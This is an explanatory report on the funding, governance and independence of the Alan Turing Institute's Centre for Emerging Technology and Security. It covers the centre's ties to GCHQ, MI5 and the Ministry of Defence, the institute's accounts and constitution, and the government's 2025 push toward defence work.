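# The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS): funding, governance and independence

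## What CETaS is and what independence means for it

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a policy research centre within the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national body for research on artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. The institute launched it in June 2022 to study how new technologies, especially AI, affect national security. CETaS researchers publish reports with recommendations for government, advise officials and run workshops. The institute is a charity that gets most of its income from public sources, and its partners include the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 and the Ministry of Defence. CETaS therefore writes about the work of organisations that its parent institute works with, so its independence matters to anyone who relies on its reports.

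Six public bodies recur in its history. GCHQ is the UK's signals intelligence agency, which intercepts communications and defends the country's networks against cyber attack. MI5, formally the Security Service, counters terrorism, espionage and other threats inside the UK. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. On the civilian side, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds research and postgraduate training in its fields. EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is the ministry responsible for UKRI. UKRI provides the institute's core funding through EPSRC, according to UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*.

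### Launch, mission and output

techUK, in *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022), reported on 8 June 2022 that the new centre would "inform UK security policy through evidence-based, interdisciplinary research on emerging technology issues". The institute used the same words a year later in the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023). Policymakers were the audience from the start. Sir Adrian Smith, then the institute's director, told Tech Monitor that the centre would bring together defence and security expertise so that they had good research to hand, and added that it would offer "new opportunities to keep the UK safe".

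CETaS opened with two papers on information in wartime. One of them, *The Information Battlefield*, argued that Western agencies had blunted Russian disinformation about Ukraine by declassifying intelligence and releasing it to the public. techUK described the paper as expert analysis. Gordon Corera of BBC News reported that two anonymous government officials had written it, in a launch report that the Sri Lankan site SLPI reposted as *New UK center will help fight information war*. One of the centre's first two publications was therefore a favourable account of a government practice, written by government officials.

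The other launch paper was more critical of the government. It found that the government's use of open-source intelligence, meaning analysis of publicly available data such as satellite images and social media posts, was fragmented, and it described a cultural bias toward classified material. One official told the researchers that open sources supplied 35% of intelligence but got 1% of the funding relative to classified sources. The criticism was substantive but limited to means, as the paper argued that the state should do more open-source intelligence and do it better.

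The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, was CETaS's partner on the open-source paper, according to both techUK and the BBC report. It is less clear whether anyone helped to found the centre itself. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote later in 2022 that the Alan Turing Institute had launched CETaS "in collaboration with the Oxford AI Network". The Stack is the only source for this claim, and neither techUK nor the Turing's annual report mentions such a network. None of these accounts names GCHQ, MI5 or Dstl as a co-founder. The government was still involved in the launch. Paul Killworth, its deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, gave an endorsement, and officials wrote one of the papers. Corera also called the centre government-funded.

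By August 2026 the wording of the mission had changed. The Alan Turing Institute's advertisement for a CETaS research associate gave it as "to strengthen UK security through pioneering research and insights on emerging technologies". The advertisement lists three ways in which CETaS helps "to protect the UK": advising the national security community on effective and responsible use of AI, assessing global threats and opportunities, and shaping policy, for instance by studying public attitudes or advising on changes to the law.

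Informing policy is different from strengthening security. A centre that exists to inform has done its job when it tells a minister that a surveillance tool works but intrudes too far on privacy to be worth keeping. That finding is harder to present as a gain for security. But a critical report can make a country safer, Smith was already talking about keeping the UK safe in 2022, and policy is still on the 2026 list. A job advertisement is also weak evidence of purpose, since its writers want to attract applicants. The change is best read as one of emphasis, in line with changes across the institute. In July 2025 the technology secretary asked the institute to shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability, as a DSIT minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). A UKRI review in 2026 recommended a single mission with security and defence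 at its core, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'*. There is no record of whether CETaS rewrote its mission before or after the technology secretary's letter, so it would be wrong to say that one led to the other.

CETaS has published long research reports and shorter analysis pieces throughout its existence. In its first year, these covered the launch topics as well as privacy-enhancing technologies in surveillance, machine learning in intelligence analysis and the security risks of AI voice cloning. Later subjects included behavioural analytics, autonomous cyber defence and generative AI, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Join the CETaS network*, which invites students, researchers and practitioners to join CETaS's free mailing and events network. In February 2026, CETaS urged ministers to plan for AI-generated disinformation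 after terror attacks and similar crises, as Horton (2026) reported in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. CETaS and a centre at Imperial College London have also studied the UK market for AI assurance (checking that AI systems are fit for use) in defence and national security, according to Imperial's *CSEP Cross-Institutional Partnerships*.

Not all of CETaS's work ends in a public report. In January 2023, CETaS and the government held a workshop on the long-term national security risks of AI with senior officials and a select group of experts from universities, companies and civil society. The 2026 advertisement lists advice to policymakers and regulators among a research associate's duties, alongside "high-profile public research reports". Such advice is harder for outsiders to judge than the reports because it leaves much less of a public record.

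### Its place in the institute

CETaS has its own name, staff and public profile, but the accounts do not show it as a separate legal entity. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) describes one charity, which is also a company limited by guarantee, and one wholly owned subsidiary, the trading company Turing Innovations Limited. It mentions CETaS only as one of the centres through which the institute does its defence work. A unit of this kind cannot sign a contract or own money in its own right, so an agency that commissions a study from CETaS has to contract with the institute or the trading company. The institute's trustees are responsible for whatever CETaS does, and CETaS serves the charity's legal purpose, "the furtherance of education for the public benefit" in the data sciences.

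CETaS is the policy arm of the institute's Defence and National Security directorate, which also includes two centres that do technical research for defence. Dstl and the institute set up the Defence AI Research Centre, originally called the AI Research Centre for Defence, in 2022 to work on basic problems of military AI, including its ethics. The AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre studies how to attack and defend computer networks, using methods such as deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

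The institute has kept CETaS with the defence laboratories, though it could have put a policy centre in the separate Digital Society and Policy function it has been building for questions from government and society at large. As a result, the CETaS researchers' nearest colleagues build things with and for the security agencies. One of the directorate's projects, Smoke and Mirrors, is a tool that creates a fake industrial control network to expose what malicious software does. The institute's annual report includes praise for the project from a research lead, identified only as Andrew F., at the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

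### The institute's ties to the security agencies, 2015 to 2022

EPSRC and the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London founded the Alan Turing Institute as a joint venture, and it began operations on 22 July 2015. Within days it had a partnership with GCHQ, which the University of Cambridge announced in *Alan Turing* together with a research grant from the Lloyd's Register Foundation and a collaboration with the computer maker Cray.

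The stated commitment was modest. GCHQ (2015) said on 5 August that it and the institute had "agreed in principle to work together", and it limited their cooperation to training and to research on data-analysis methods for "open access and commercial environments", meaning methods that anyone might use. GCHQ's then director, Robert Hannigan, said in ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research* that the institute would let his researchers and their counterparts in defence work with the best in the field.

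Two years after the agreement in principle, on 28 June 2017, the institute announced a partnership with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, Research Professional News reported. Dstl and the military's Joint Forces Command would take part, and the institute appointed Mark Briers to direct defence and security research. The subjects were still broad (intelligent data systems, securing cyberspace, privacy and trust), but defence now had its own programme at the institute, and CETaS later developed within it.

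The institute and MI5 did not make their "ongoing partnership" public until August 2022, according to the institute's 2022-23 report. The stated aims were to allow closer working and to help MI5's use of AI keep pace with threats. This is much closer to an agency's operations than the open methods of 2015. The Stack dated the collaboration to 2017, partly by inference, since its reporter wrote that the two had worked together within the defence programme "presumably since its establishment".

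Whatever its exact starting date, the Turing Institute's partnership with MI5 was already under way when they disclosed it, about two months after CETaS opened. A reader of the launch papers in June 2022 could have known that the Institute worked with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, but not that it worked with MI5.

### Four kinds of independence

People who call a research centre independent may mean any of four things:

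- Legal independence: no outside body has the legal power to direct the organisation.
- Financial independence: the organisation could lose any one funder and carry on.
- Agenda independence: the researchers choose which questions to study.
- Editorial independence: the researchers decide what their findings say and whether to publish them.

Each kind of independence calls for different evidence. Legal independence depends on constitutions, membership rules and grant conditions. CETaS is not a legal entity, so this test applies to the institute. Financial independence can be judged from accounts, but separately for the institute and CETaS, because the institute might survive the loss of a funder that CETaS could not do without. Judging independence over the agenda requires knowing who proposed each study and what nobody proposed. Editorial independence depends on contract terms and on who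 sees drafts before publication, and the most telling evidence of it is a published finding that is unwelcome to the funder.

An organisation can be independent by three of the four definitions but not by the fourth. Suppose a charity studies port safety. No ministry or company has any power over its board. Twenty shipping firms and port owners buy research from it, none provides more than a tenth of its income, and it could manage without any one of them. Under its contracts, the researchers have final say over the text and the right to publish, and more than once they have embarrassed the firm that paid. But the charity starts a study only when a customer orders one. Customers order studies of crane accidents, cargo theft and attacks on control systems. None orders a study of whether dockers work too many hours, and in twenty years the charity publishes nothing on the subject. Someone who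 checked each report for bias would find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, a reader would need to see the complete list of titles and already suspect what ought to be on it.

CETaS takes commissions from the agencies it writes about. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned its report on AI in intelligence analysis, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges UK Government to use AI tools for security*. Such a commission sets the question but can leave the researchers free to reach their own answer. The institute's 2022-23 report blurs this distinction. It calls the centre's research "independent" and, on the same page, prints Killworth's praise for a research agenda that "speaks directly to the needs of national security leaders". Both descriptions can be true if "independent" means that the researchers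 write what they find, but Killworth's praise is a reason to doubt that they also choose what to study.

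## Who pays for CETaS

The Alan Turing Institute's accounts contain no budget for CETaS, so an outsider has to estimate the centre's funding from the institute's total income. According to the audited accounts for the year to 31 March 2025, the charity and its trading company together had income of £49.0m and spent £58.1m. The institute drew on its reserves to fill the gap, which arose while it was starting new projects and still reviewing the old ones. These are the latest accounts listed on the Charity Commission's public register, in *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. The trustees signed them in December 2025, so the 2025-26 accounts are likely to follow around the end of 2026.

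### How money can reach the centre

The institute's largest source of income is its core grant from EPSRC, worth £100m over the five years from April 2024 to March 2029. The grant started at £18m in 2024-25 and rises by £1m a year, to £22m in 2028-29. After small adjustments, the institute recorded £17.8m for 2024-25, about 36% of group income. The grant covers core operating costs, including rent on the institute's offices in the British Library. EPSRC does not tie it to a single project, so the institute can spend some of it on CETaS, either directly on salaries or indirectly on the offices and support staff the centre shares with other parts of the institute.

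Defence and national security was one of three "grand challenges" for research, alongside health and the environment, when UKRI announced the grant. The government has since asked for more defence work. In an exchange published by Parallel Parliament, a peer asked how ministers would stop the institute's new cyber-defence programme from affecting the funding of its other AI research. The minister replied in November 2025, describing the shift toward defence but naming no safeguard. A larger share of the core grant could make CETaS more independent, since it would need fewer commissions from the agencies.

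Turing Innovations Limited, the institute's trading company, brought in £14.4m in 2024-25, about 29% of group income, and spent £14.1m. The institute's defence and security programme operates through this company. CETaS belongs to the Defence and National Security directorate, so the company probably handles much of its funding, but the accounts do not show this. Nor do they show whether all of the £14.4m came from the security partners.

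Partners can also pay for a single project. For example, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned CETaS to study AI in intelligence analysis. Tsolova (2024) reported for techUK, in *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI*, that the study took seven months of research inside government. Such payments may well pass through Turing Innovations Limited and so be part of the £14.4m. Unlike core funding, they stop when the study is finished.

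Other project money goes to the charity itself. DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research body, paid about £1.0m in 2024-25, down from £1.6m the year before. Its researchers work with the institute's defence programme on methods for analysing datasets that mix images, text and audio. Because this is laboratory work, little of the money is likely to reach CETaS. It is also unclear how much, if any, CETaS receives from the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024 with more than £8m. *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* (Horton, 2024) lists the institute as one of the laboratory's delivery partners, but the institute's accounts have no separate line for it.

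In 2024-25, the institute gave a grant of £477,337 to GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute does not explain in its accounts what the grant was for.

### Grants, contracts and the trading company

A grant usually supports work that the recipient has proposed. The funder sets conditions and can check how the recipient spent the money, but it does not buy the result. A recipient that claims too much has to repay the excess. The institute, for example, owed EPSRC £837,579 after overclaiming on a separate award in 2023-24. Under a contract for services, the customer buys work that it has specified, and the supplier delivers it for an agreed price and may keep a profit. The contract also sets out who owns the results and who may publish them.

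One such purchase appears in Contracts Finder's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), a notice on the government's procurement site. Turing Innovations Limited won a £107,166.82 contract for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) between February and May 2024. The buyer held no competition because, according to a later notice, Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, no other supplier could do the job for technical reasons. The contract was for security testing, not policy research, so it is little guide to the price of a CETaS report, but it suggests some government customers would find the institute hard to replace. Turing Innovations Limited would need about 134 contracts of this size to reach its 2024-25 income, so it probably has some much larger agreements.

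Charities often sell services through a separate company for tax reasons. A charity's trading profits are exempt from tax mainly when the trade serves the charity's purpose. If that purpose is public education, research that a customer buys for its own use may not qualify. A subsidiary can sell such research, donate its profits to the charity under gift aid and deduct the donation from its taxable profit. If a contract goes wrong, the customer's claim is also against the subsidiary, not the charity. The institute's subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited, paid it £980,109 in gift aid in 2024-25, about half the £1.97m it had paid a year earlier.

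The gift is small compared with the £8.5m the institute charged the company for staff and other costs in 2024-25, up from £5.8m in 2023-24. The company therefore pays for staff the institute supplies, who may include any CETaS researcher who works on a contract.

The security programme can also pass money on to researchers outside the institute. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024) offered to pay for researchers' salaries, travel, computing and overheads. Successful applicants would receive the money under the programme's "Research Service Agreement", so their work would also take the form of a service.

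Contracts have become much more important to the institute since CETaS opened, as the Charity Commission figures show:

| Year to 31 March | Total income | Government grants | Government contracts | Contracts as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £37.3m | £19.0m | £2.9m | 8% |
| 2022 | £51.1m | £35.0m | £2.7m | 5% |
| 2023 | £52.5m | £32.1m | £5.6m | 11% |
| 2024 | £45.0m | £21.9m | £9.0m | 20% |
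| 2025 | £49.0m | £24.2m | £12.9m | 26% |

The contract figures cover all of government, not only the security partners. But the rise began in 2022-23, when CETaS and the Defence AI Research Centre opened, and defence work seems the only likely explanation for most of the growth.

### What would happen if a funder left

One test of the institute's financial independence is how much worse off it would be if GCHQ, MI5, the Ministry of Defence and Dstl all stopped funding it. If they had supplied all of Turing Innovations Limited's income, the institute would lose £14.4m a year. It would also stop spending money on their projects, and if all of the company's £14.1m of costs ended at once, the institute would be only £0.3m a year worse off.

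The institute's costs would not fall that fast. The £8.5m it charges the company is largely for staff and services that the charity would still have to pay for until it found them other work or made people redundant. The charity's general fund, which it can spend as it likes, had a surplus of £4.8m in 2024-25. If the trustees used that surplus to cover these costs instead of new projects, and made no cuts, the charity would still be short by £3.7m a year. The institute had £11.1m of free reserves, meaning money not set aside for anything, which would cover the shortfall for about three years. However, the trustees' policy is to keep at least £9.2m in reserve, and they would fall below that within about six months. They would have to make cuts, but the institute would probably survive.

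Losing the core grant would be far more serious. It supplied £17.8m of the general fund's £20.9m income, and no block of project work would end with it, so the institute would still have to pay for rent, the finance department and management. On the same assumptions, it would be short by about £13.0m a year and would use up its free reserves in ten months. The institute could therefore probably continue as a smaller organisation without its security partners, but it could not continue for long without EPSRC unless another funder replaced the money.

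The two sources of money are partly linked, although this calculation treats them as separate. Both are public money, and government grants and contracts together made up about three-quarters of the institute's income in 2024-25. If GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence left, the institute would struggle to carry out the security mission in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, and the core grant might be at risk as well. Staff have already alleged that a minister threatened to withdraw funding over the amount of defence research, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

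CETaS could be much more exposed than its parent to the loss of security contracts. The accounts do not give the real figures, so this example uses invented ones. If the centre costs £2m a year and security contracts pay £1.5m of that, losing them would cut the institute's income by about 3% and the centre's by 75%. CETaS has no reserves of its own to cover the gap while it looks for other customers, so its survival would depend on whether the trustees chose to spend the institute's general funds on it.

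CETaS would lose access as well as money. The study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ depended on research across the intelligence agencies and the bodies that assess their findings. A foundation could replace an agency's fee, but it could not give researchers access to the agency. CETaS could look for other work, such as reports based on public sources, but that would change the kind of centre it is.

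The accounts are also consistent with CETaS being funded mainly by the core grant and taking only occasional commissions. In that case, it could lose every security customer and keep most of its staff.

### What is missing from the accounts

Four figures would settle most of these questions, and the accounts give none of them:

- CETaS's yearly income and spending
- the amount of the core grant that goes to CETaS
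- the amounts that GCHQ, MI5, the Ministry of Defence and Dstl each pay the institute
- the price of any report that an agency commissioned from CETaS

The gap is partly due to how the institute records its income. The charity lists research grants by partner, which shows that DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence laboratory, paid £1,011,760. But the institute reports the trading company's sales as one total, so it doesn't disclose what Britain's own agencies pay. It also groups GCHQ, Dstl, MI5 and the Ministry of Defence under a single entry, "UK Defence and Security", in its list of nine strategic partners. The trading company's own filings are unlikely to help much, because it files accounts as a small company, according to Endole's *Turing Innovations Limited*, and the law requires less detail from small companies.

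Other organisations are plainer about their funders. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy body that the Nuffield Foundation set up with the Alan Turing Institute and others, names the foundation as its funder and acknowledges additional support on its public page *Our funders*. The Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security (RISCS), which studies the human and social side of cyber security, is a close comparison because its funder is part of GCHQ. RISCS's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) states that the National Cyber Security Centre funds it and the University of Bristol hosts it. An intelligence agency's involvement therefore does not prevent a research body from naming its main funder. GCHQ also let CETaS name it as a customer for the study of AI in intelligence analysis. Secrecy may explain why the sums are missing, but it is a poor explanation for leaving out the names.

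The missing figures might be available through a request under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, which gives anyone the right to ask a public authority for information it holds. It is unclear whether the institute counts as a public authority. It is a charity and a company, but its members are a public research council and five universities, and the Act covers some companies that public bodies own. The institute's accounts do not mention freedom of information, but they list data protection, charity law and company law only as examples of the rules it must follow, so the omission does not settle the question.

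Even if the institute had to answer requests, section 23 of the Act would exempt any information that came from, or relates to, the security bodies it lists, which include GCHQ and MI5. The exemption is absolute, so an authority does not have to consider whether disclosure would be in the public interest. The two agencies are outside the Act, so they do not have to answer requests either. The Ministry of Defence does have to answer them, and it generally has to weigh the public interest before withholding details of a payment on grounds of defence or national security.

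A freedom of information request to UKRI about the core grant would be more likely to succeed. According to UKRI's *Make a freedom of information (FOI) request*, people can ask for any information it holds about how it does business, which should include the grant's conditions. Success is still far from certain. Government departments received 10,092 requests in the third quarter of 2023 and granted 2,931 (29%) in full, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. UKRI can also release only what it holds, and because the grant is general, the Turing Institute may never have told UKRI how much of it went to CETaS.

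## Who governs CETaS and who advises it

CETaS answers to the institute's trustees through several layers of management. The trustees set the institute's strategy, approve its budget and recruit the chief executive, who runs it day to day. The chief executive is George Williamson, who came from HMGCC, the government's secure communications centre. The Defence and National Security directorate reports to him, and the director of CETaS works within that directorate. The Alan Turing Institute's 2024-25 annual report names Tim Watson as the director for defence and national security. It lists no managers below him, so it does not name the head of CETaS.

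The trustees are part-time. The board meets formally up to five times a year, and in September 2026 the institute was seeking new, unpaid trustees who could give about twenty days a year, according to its *Appointment of Non-Executive Director and Member of the Board of Trustees (x2)*. Trustees are unlikely to examine individual CETaS studies, so managers probably make most decisions about them. But the institute's leaders can end a line of research. In 2024-25 they reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, complete or spin out 78 of them.

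The directors of Turing Innovations Limited also oversee work that goes through the company. They report regularly to the trustees, whose Audit and Risk Committee reviews the company's accounts. The charity owns the whole company, so it can replace the directors.

### The 2024 constitution

The institute's constitution consists of its articles of association and a joint venture agreement between its members. The institute updated both on 8 February 2024. The members are EPSRC and the five universities that founded the institute with it. They have a role like that of shareholders, except that they cannot take profits. The main rules about the board are:

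- Each member has the right to one trustee. It can nominate a shortlist, but the board makes the final choice.
- The board appoints independent trustees through open recruitment. There must be at least as many of them as there are trustees nominated by members.
- The chair is an independent trustee and has the casting vote. The board needs a supermajority to appoint a chair but only a simple majority to remove one.

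If all six members used their right to nominate a trustee, the board would also need at least six independent trustees. On a board of twelve, EPSRC's nominee would have one vote. If the six member-nominated trustees voted to close CETaS and the six independent trustees voted to keep it, the chair would break the tie and CETaS would stay open.

The actual board was smaller, with nine trustees when they signed the accounts in December 2025. Four came from Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London, and the other five, including the chair, were independent. Cambridge had no trustee after Frank Kelly retired in April 2025. EPSRC, the institute's largest funder, had no trustee either. Kedar Pandya, an EPSRC official, was an advisory member of the board who could speak at meetings but not vote.

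The members also have powers that the annual report describes as broadly those in company law. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, members can remove a director by a simple majority and change the articles with 75% of the vote. With one vote each, the six members would need four votes to remove a trustee and five to change the articles. EPSRC could not do either alone or block the other five members from doing so. The joint venture agreement may set stricter terms.

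EPSRC is the only member that is part of central government. GCHQ, MI5, the Ministry of Defence and Dstl are not members and have no right to nominate a trustee. But under these rules an "independent" trustee is simply one whom no member nominated, so a former head of GCHQ would qualify. The balance on the board therefore does much less to protect the institute from the security agencies than from its universities and EPSRC.

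The new constitution came shortly before a critical review of the institute, which EPSRC (2024) published in April 2024. EPSRC had asked a panel of independent experts to assess the institute's first five years of core funding. The panel found clear value in the institute's work but called its governance a "hindrance", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). That September, The Alan Turing Institute (2024) reported that it had revised its governance with the agreement of the founding universities. The panel did its work in 2023, so its criticism probably applies mainly to the earlier constitution.

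The review also advised EPSRC on the institute's future, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The core grant followed, and EPSRC attached conditions to it. The institute's annual report says the board's decision to concentrate on fewer projects was "in line with" those conditions. EPSRC was therefore already shaping the institute's strategy through its grant terms more than a year before a minister asked the institute to turn to defence.

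### Advisers without a vote

The Strategic Partners Board advises the trustees and senior managers on the institute's research portfolio but cannot approve or stop a project. The annual report does not list its members. The institute counts "UK Defence and Security" among its strategic partners, so the agencies may well have a seat, but the only evidence that partners sit on the board is its name. The annual report mentions no advisory board for CETaS, but it describes only bodies that serve the whole institute, so CETaS could have one of its own.

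The trustees are free to ignore a partner's advice, but that is hard to do when the partner also pays for research. Outside scientists could balance that advice, since they have less to gain from a particular choice of projects. In April 2026, however, UKRI recommended "reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny", which implies that the institute had let it lapse. If so, the institute had no formal channel for advice from independent scientists during a period when it had one for its partners.

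### The technology secretary's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". Sovereign capabilities are technologies that the UK can develop and control for itself. The institute's strategy at the time, Turing 2.0, also covered health and the environment. Kyle wanted an executive team with a relevant background to lead the change, according to *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025). He acknowledged the institute's independence, but argued that its reliance on public funding made it imperative that taxpayers got value for money.

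In his letter, Kyle said that the institute should continue to receive the money it needed for its reforms, and that the government would maintain research funding from defence and national security for three years. But he said that the government might review the institute's long-term funding in 2026, and that further investment would depend on the "delivery of the vision" in the letter, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

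Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reported that Kyle also expected the reforms to reduce the institute's dependence on government money from 2026-27. A turn to defence makes that difficult, because the government is the main customer for defence research in the UK. If the institute gave up health projects with private or charitable backing, it could end up more dependent on the state.

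Kyle also promised that the government would place more defence and national security staff inside the institute and supply it with "refreshed high-quality research problems". Both would bring the government closer to the institute's daily work. Officials on such placements often remain employees of their own department or agency, so they may work beside the institute's researchers while still answering to that employer. The research problems matter more for the institute's freedom to set its agenda than for its legal independence, since the trustees could decline them.

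Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, replied on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" defence work and to strengthen relationships with the defence and security communities "at executive and board level", Times Higher Education reported. They said the institute would also continue high-impact work on health and the environment where it could support the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. They presented the change as the institute's duty at a time of national need.

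The reply came about six weeks after the letter. The government kept pursuing the changes after Kyle left the post. In September 2025 Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament that the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver them, according to Parallel Parliament. The ministry may also have changed since then. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published an evaluation of the UK's public AI supercomputers in November 2026.

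### A new chief executive and a regulator's advice

Innes resigned on 27 August 2025, twelve days after the reply. When her departure became public in early September, government sources pointed to Kyle's letter, according to The Guardian's *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025). Innes instead said that the restructuring was coming to an end and it was the right time for new leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*. She had also faced opposition inside the institute, where 93 members of staff signed a letter at the end of 2024 expressing a lack of confidence in its leaders. The minister's demand probably contributed to her departure, but this record doesn't show whether she would have stayed without it.

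The trustees, not Kyle, had the power to dismiss Innes and choose her successor, but they wanted much the same things from the next chief executive as he did. They were looking for someone to deepen work with defence and security partners and strengthen expertise in the field, including on the board, according to Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift*. Williamson's career at HMGCC fitted that description well.

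Staff had meanwhile complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They raised eight issues, including misuse of public funds and a culture of "fear and defensiveness", according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. They alleged that the institute had made spending decisions without evidence of oversight by the trustees. They also said that Kyle's letter had caused "a crisis in governance" and that the institute could collapse if it lost the core grant. The allegation about oversight matters for independence because trustees who do not examine managers' spending are also less likely to challenge a minister's requests.

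An earlier complaint had gone to UKRI, which passed it on without investigating. Vallance explained that the institute was "an independent organisation" responsible for handling complaints about itself, according to Parallel Parliament. An independent investigation found no concerns, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. Two months after a minister had asked for new leaders, the government thus cited the institute's independence as a reason to stay out of a staff complaint. The two positions are legally compatible, because a funder can decide what to pay for without taking over an employer's duties. But they left staff with few places to take a complaint about the institute's leaders.

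By early September 2025 the Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported. In March 2026 it gave the trustees formal advice, without opening a statutory inquiry. An inquiry is the Commission's most serious form of investigation and lets it suspend trustees or order them to take particular steps. Formal advice leaves the decisions with the trustees, but the Commission can later take into account a failure to follow it.

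The trustees kept control of the charity, which is reassuring about their legal position. The outcome is weaker evidence about their relationship with the government, because most of the complaint the BBC described concerned money, management and culture. The Commission could have advised on all of those without deciding whether the trustees had given a minister too much influence.

### The funder's reviews and the new board

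In April 2026 UKRI published the findings of a midterm review, which praised the institute's scientific excellence but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". Besides outside scientific advice and a single mission centred on resilience, security and defence, the review recommended:

- clearer priorities and more transparent governance
- better engagement with important stakeholders, including representation on the board
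- a framework for value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

UKRI's summary does not name the stakeholders who should be on the board. EPSRC already has a right to a trustee, so it could gain a vote without a change to the constitution. Neither GCHQ nor the Ministry of Defence could nominate a trustee under the present rules. The members would have to change those rules, or the board would have to recruit someone from the security sector as an independent trustee.

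UKRI said it would help the institute write a plan by September 2026, with "critical success factors" that someone independent would then assess. A funder that helps write a charity's plan and define success has considerable influence over it, even if the trustees formally adopt the plan. By the end of November the verdict had improved, with a midterm review finding that the institute had made "positive progress" on value for money and was on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).

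The board was changing at the same time. Gurr had chaired it since July 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, and his departure led to a search for a successor in summer 2026. The new chair would be paid for about 30 days' work a year, while other trustees are volunteers. The job includes representing the institute to government, funders and the defence and security agencies. Candidates had to hold security clearance or be willing to obtain it, according to *Chair*, an advertisement by Perrett Laver, the recruitment firm running the search.

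The clearance requirement gives the government some influence over who can chair the charity. The trustees choose the chair, but government vetting officials decide who gets clearance, and a candidate they turned down might be unable to do the job. There is a practical case for the rule, because a chair without clearance could not see some of the work the board is responsible for. The government's influence also depends on a condition that the institute set and the trustees could drop.

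The institute also advertised for at least two other trustees in May and June, and for two more in September. In September it asked for experience in human resources or senior expertise in "Defence, Security and National Resilience", and said that the board would have a central role in "aligning the Institute's renewed direction with government and funders". New trustees from the security world could question the agencies' requests more effectively than outsiders could, because they would know what the agencies need and when secrecy is justified. They might also share the agencies' assumptions, so the board would need to keep enough people from other backgrounds to notice if they did.

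### Public money and a charity's own purposes

The government may have behaved as any large funder might. In a statement quoted in Packer's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, DSIT argued that the government was entitled to a say in the institute's future because public money pays for so much of its work. Ministers answer to Parliament for public spending, and they would be open to criticism if they funded a national institute and took no interest in whether it met national needs. British research policy also allows ministers to set broad priorities. Under the Haldane principle, which the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* put into law, they are supposed to leave decisions about individual research proposals to expert assessment. A request for more defence research is compatible with that principle, but an instruction to fund or reject a particular study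 would be much harder to justify.

The other reading starts from charity law. The Charity Commission's guidance *The Independence of Charities from the State* explains that a charity must exist to carry out its charitable purposes, not to implement government policy or follow government directions. A charity may still take public money or work toward the same ends as the government, but its trustees must decide for themselves that the arrangement serves its purposes. The institute's charitable purpose is education for the public benefit in the data sciences.

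Defence research can serve the charity's purpose, as can research on health or the climate. But English charity law generally treats research as educational only if the results are meant to reach other people. Secret work for a single customer would be hard to justify as educational, though the trading company can do it and give its profits to the charity. CETaS's public reports fit the charity's purpose more easily than much of the directorate's other work.

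The institute's agreement with Kyle does not by itself show that the trustees broke this rule. They had to consider the consequences of refusing, since the charity could not have continued for long without the core grant. They could have been acting in the charity's interests if they accepted a narrower programme to keep the grant, but they would have acted improperly if they agreed simply because a minister had asked. Their minutes from July and August 2025 would be the best evidence of why they agreed, particularly if they show whether the board considered the charity's purpose and any alternatives.

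On the narrow definition, the institute is legally independent of the government and the security agencies. Kyle's letter was a proposal, as a minister later told Parliament, and the trustees could have rejected it. EPSRC can set conditions on its grant but cannot outvote the rest of the board. The Charity Commission has legal powers over the institute, similar to those it has over other charities, but it cannot run a charity in place of the trustees. However, the trustees can refuse the government only by risking most of the institute's unrestricted income, so they are unlikely to do so often.

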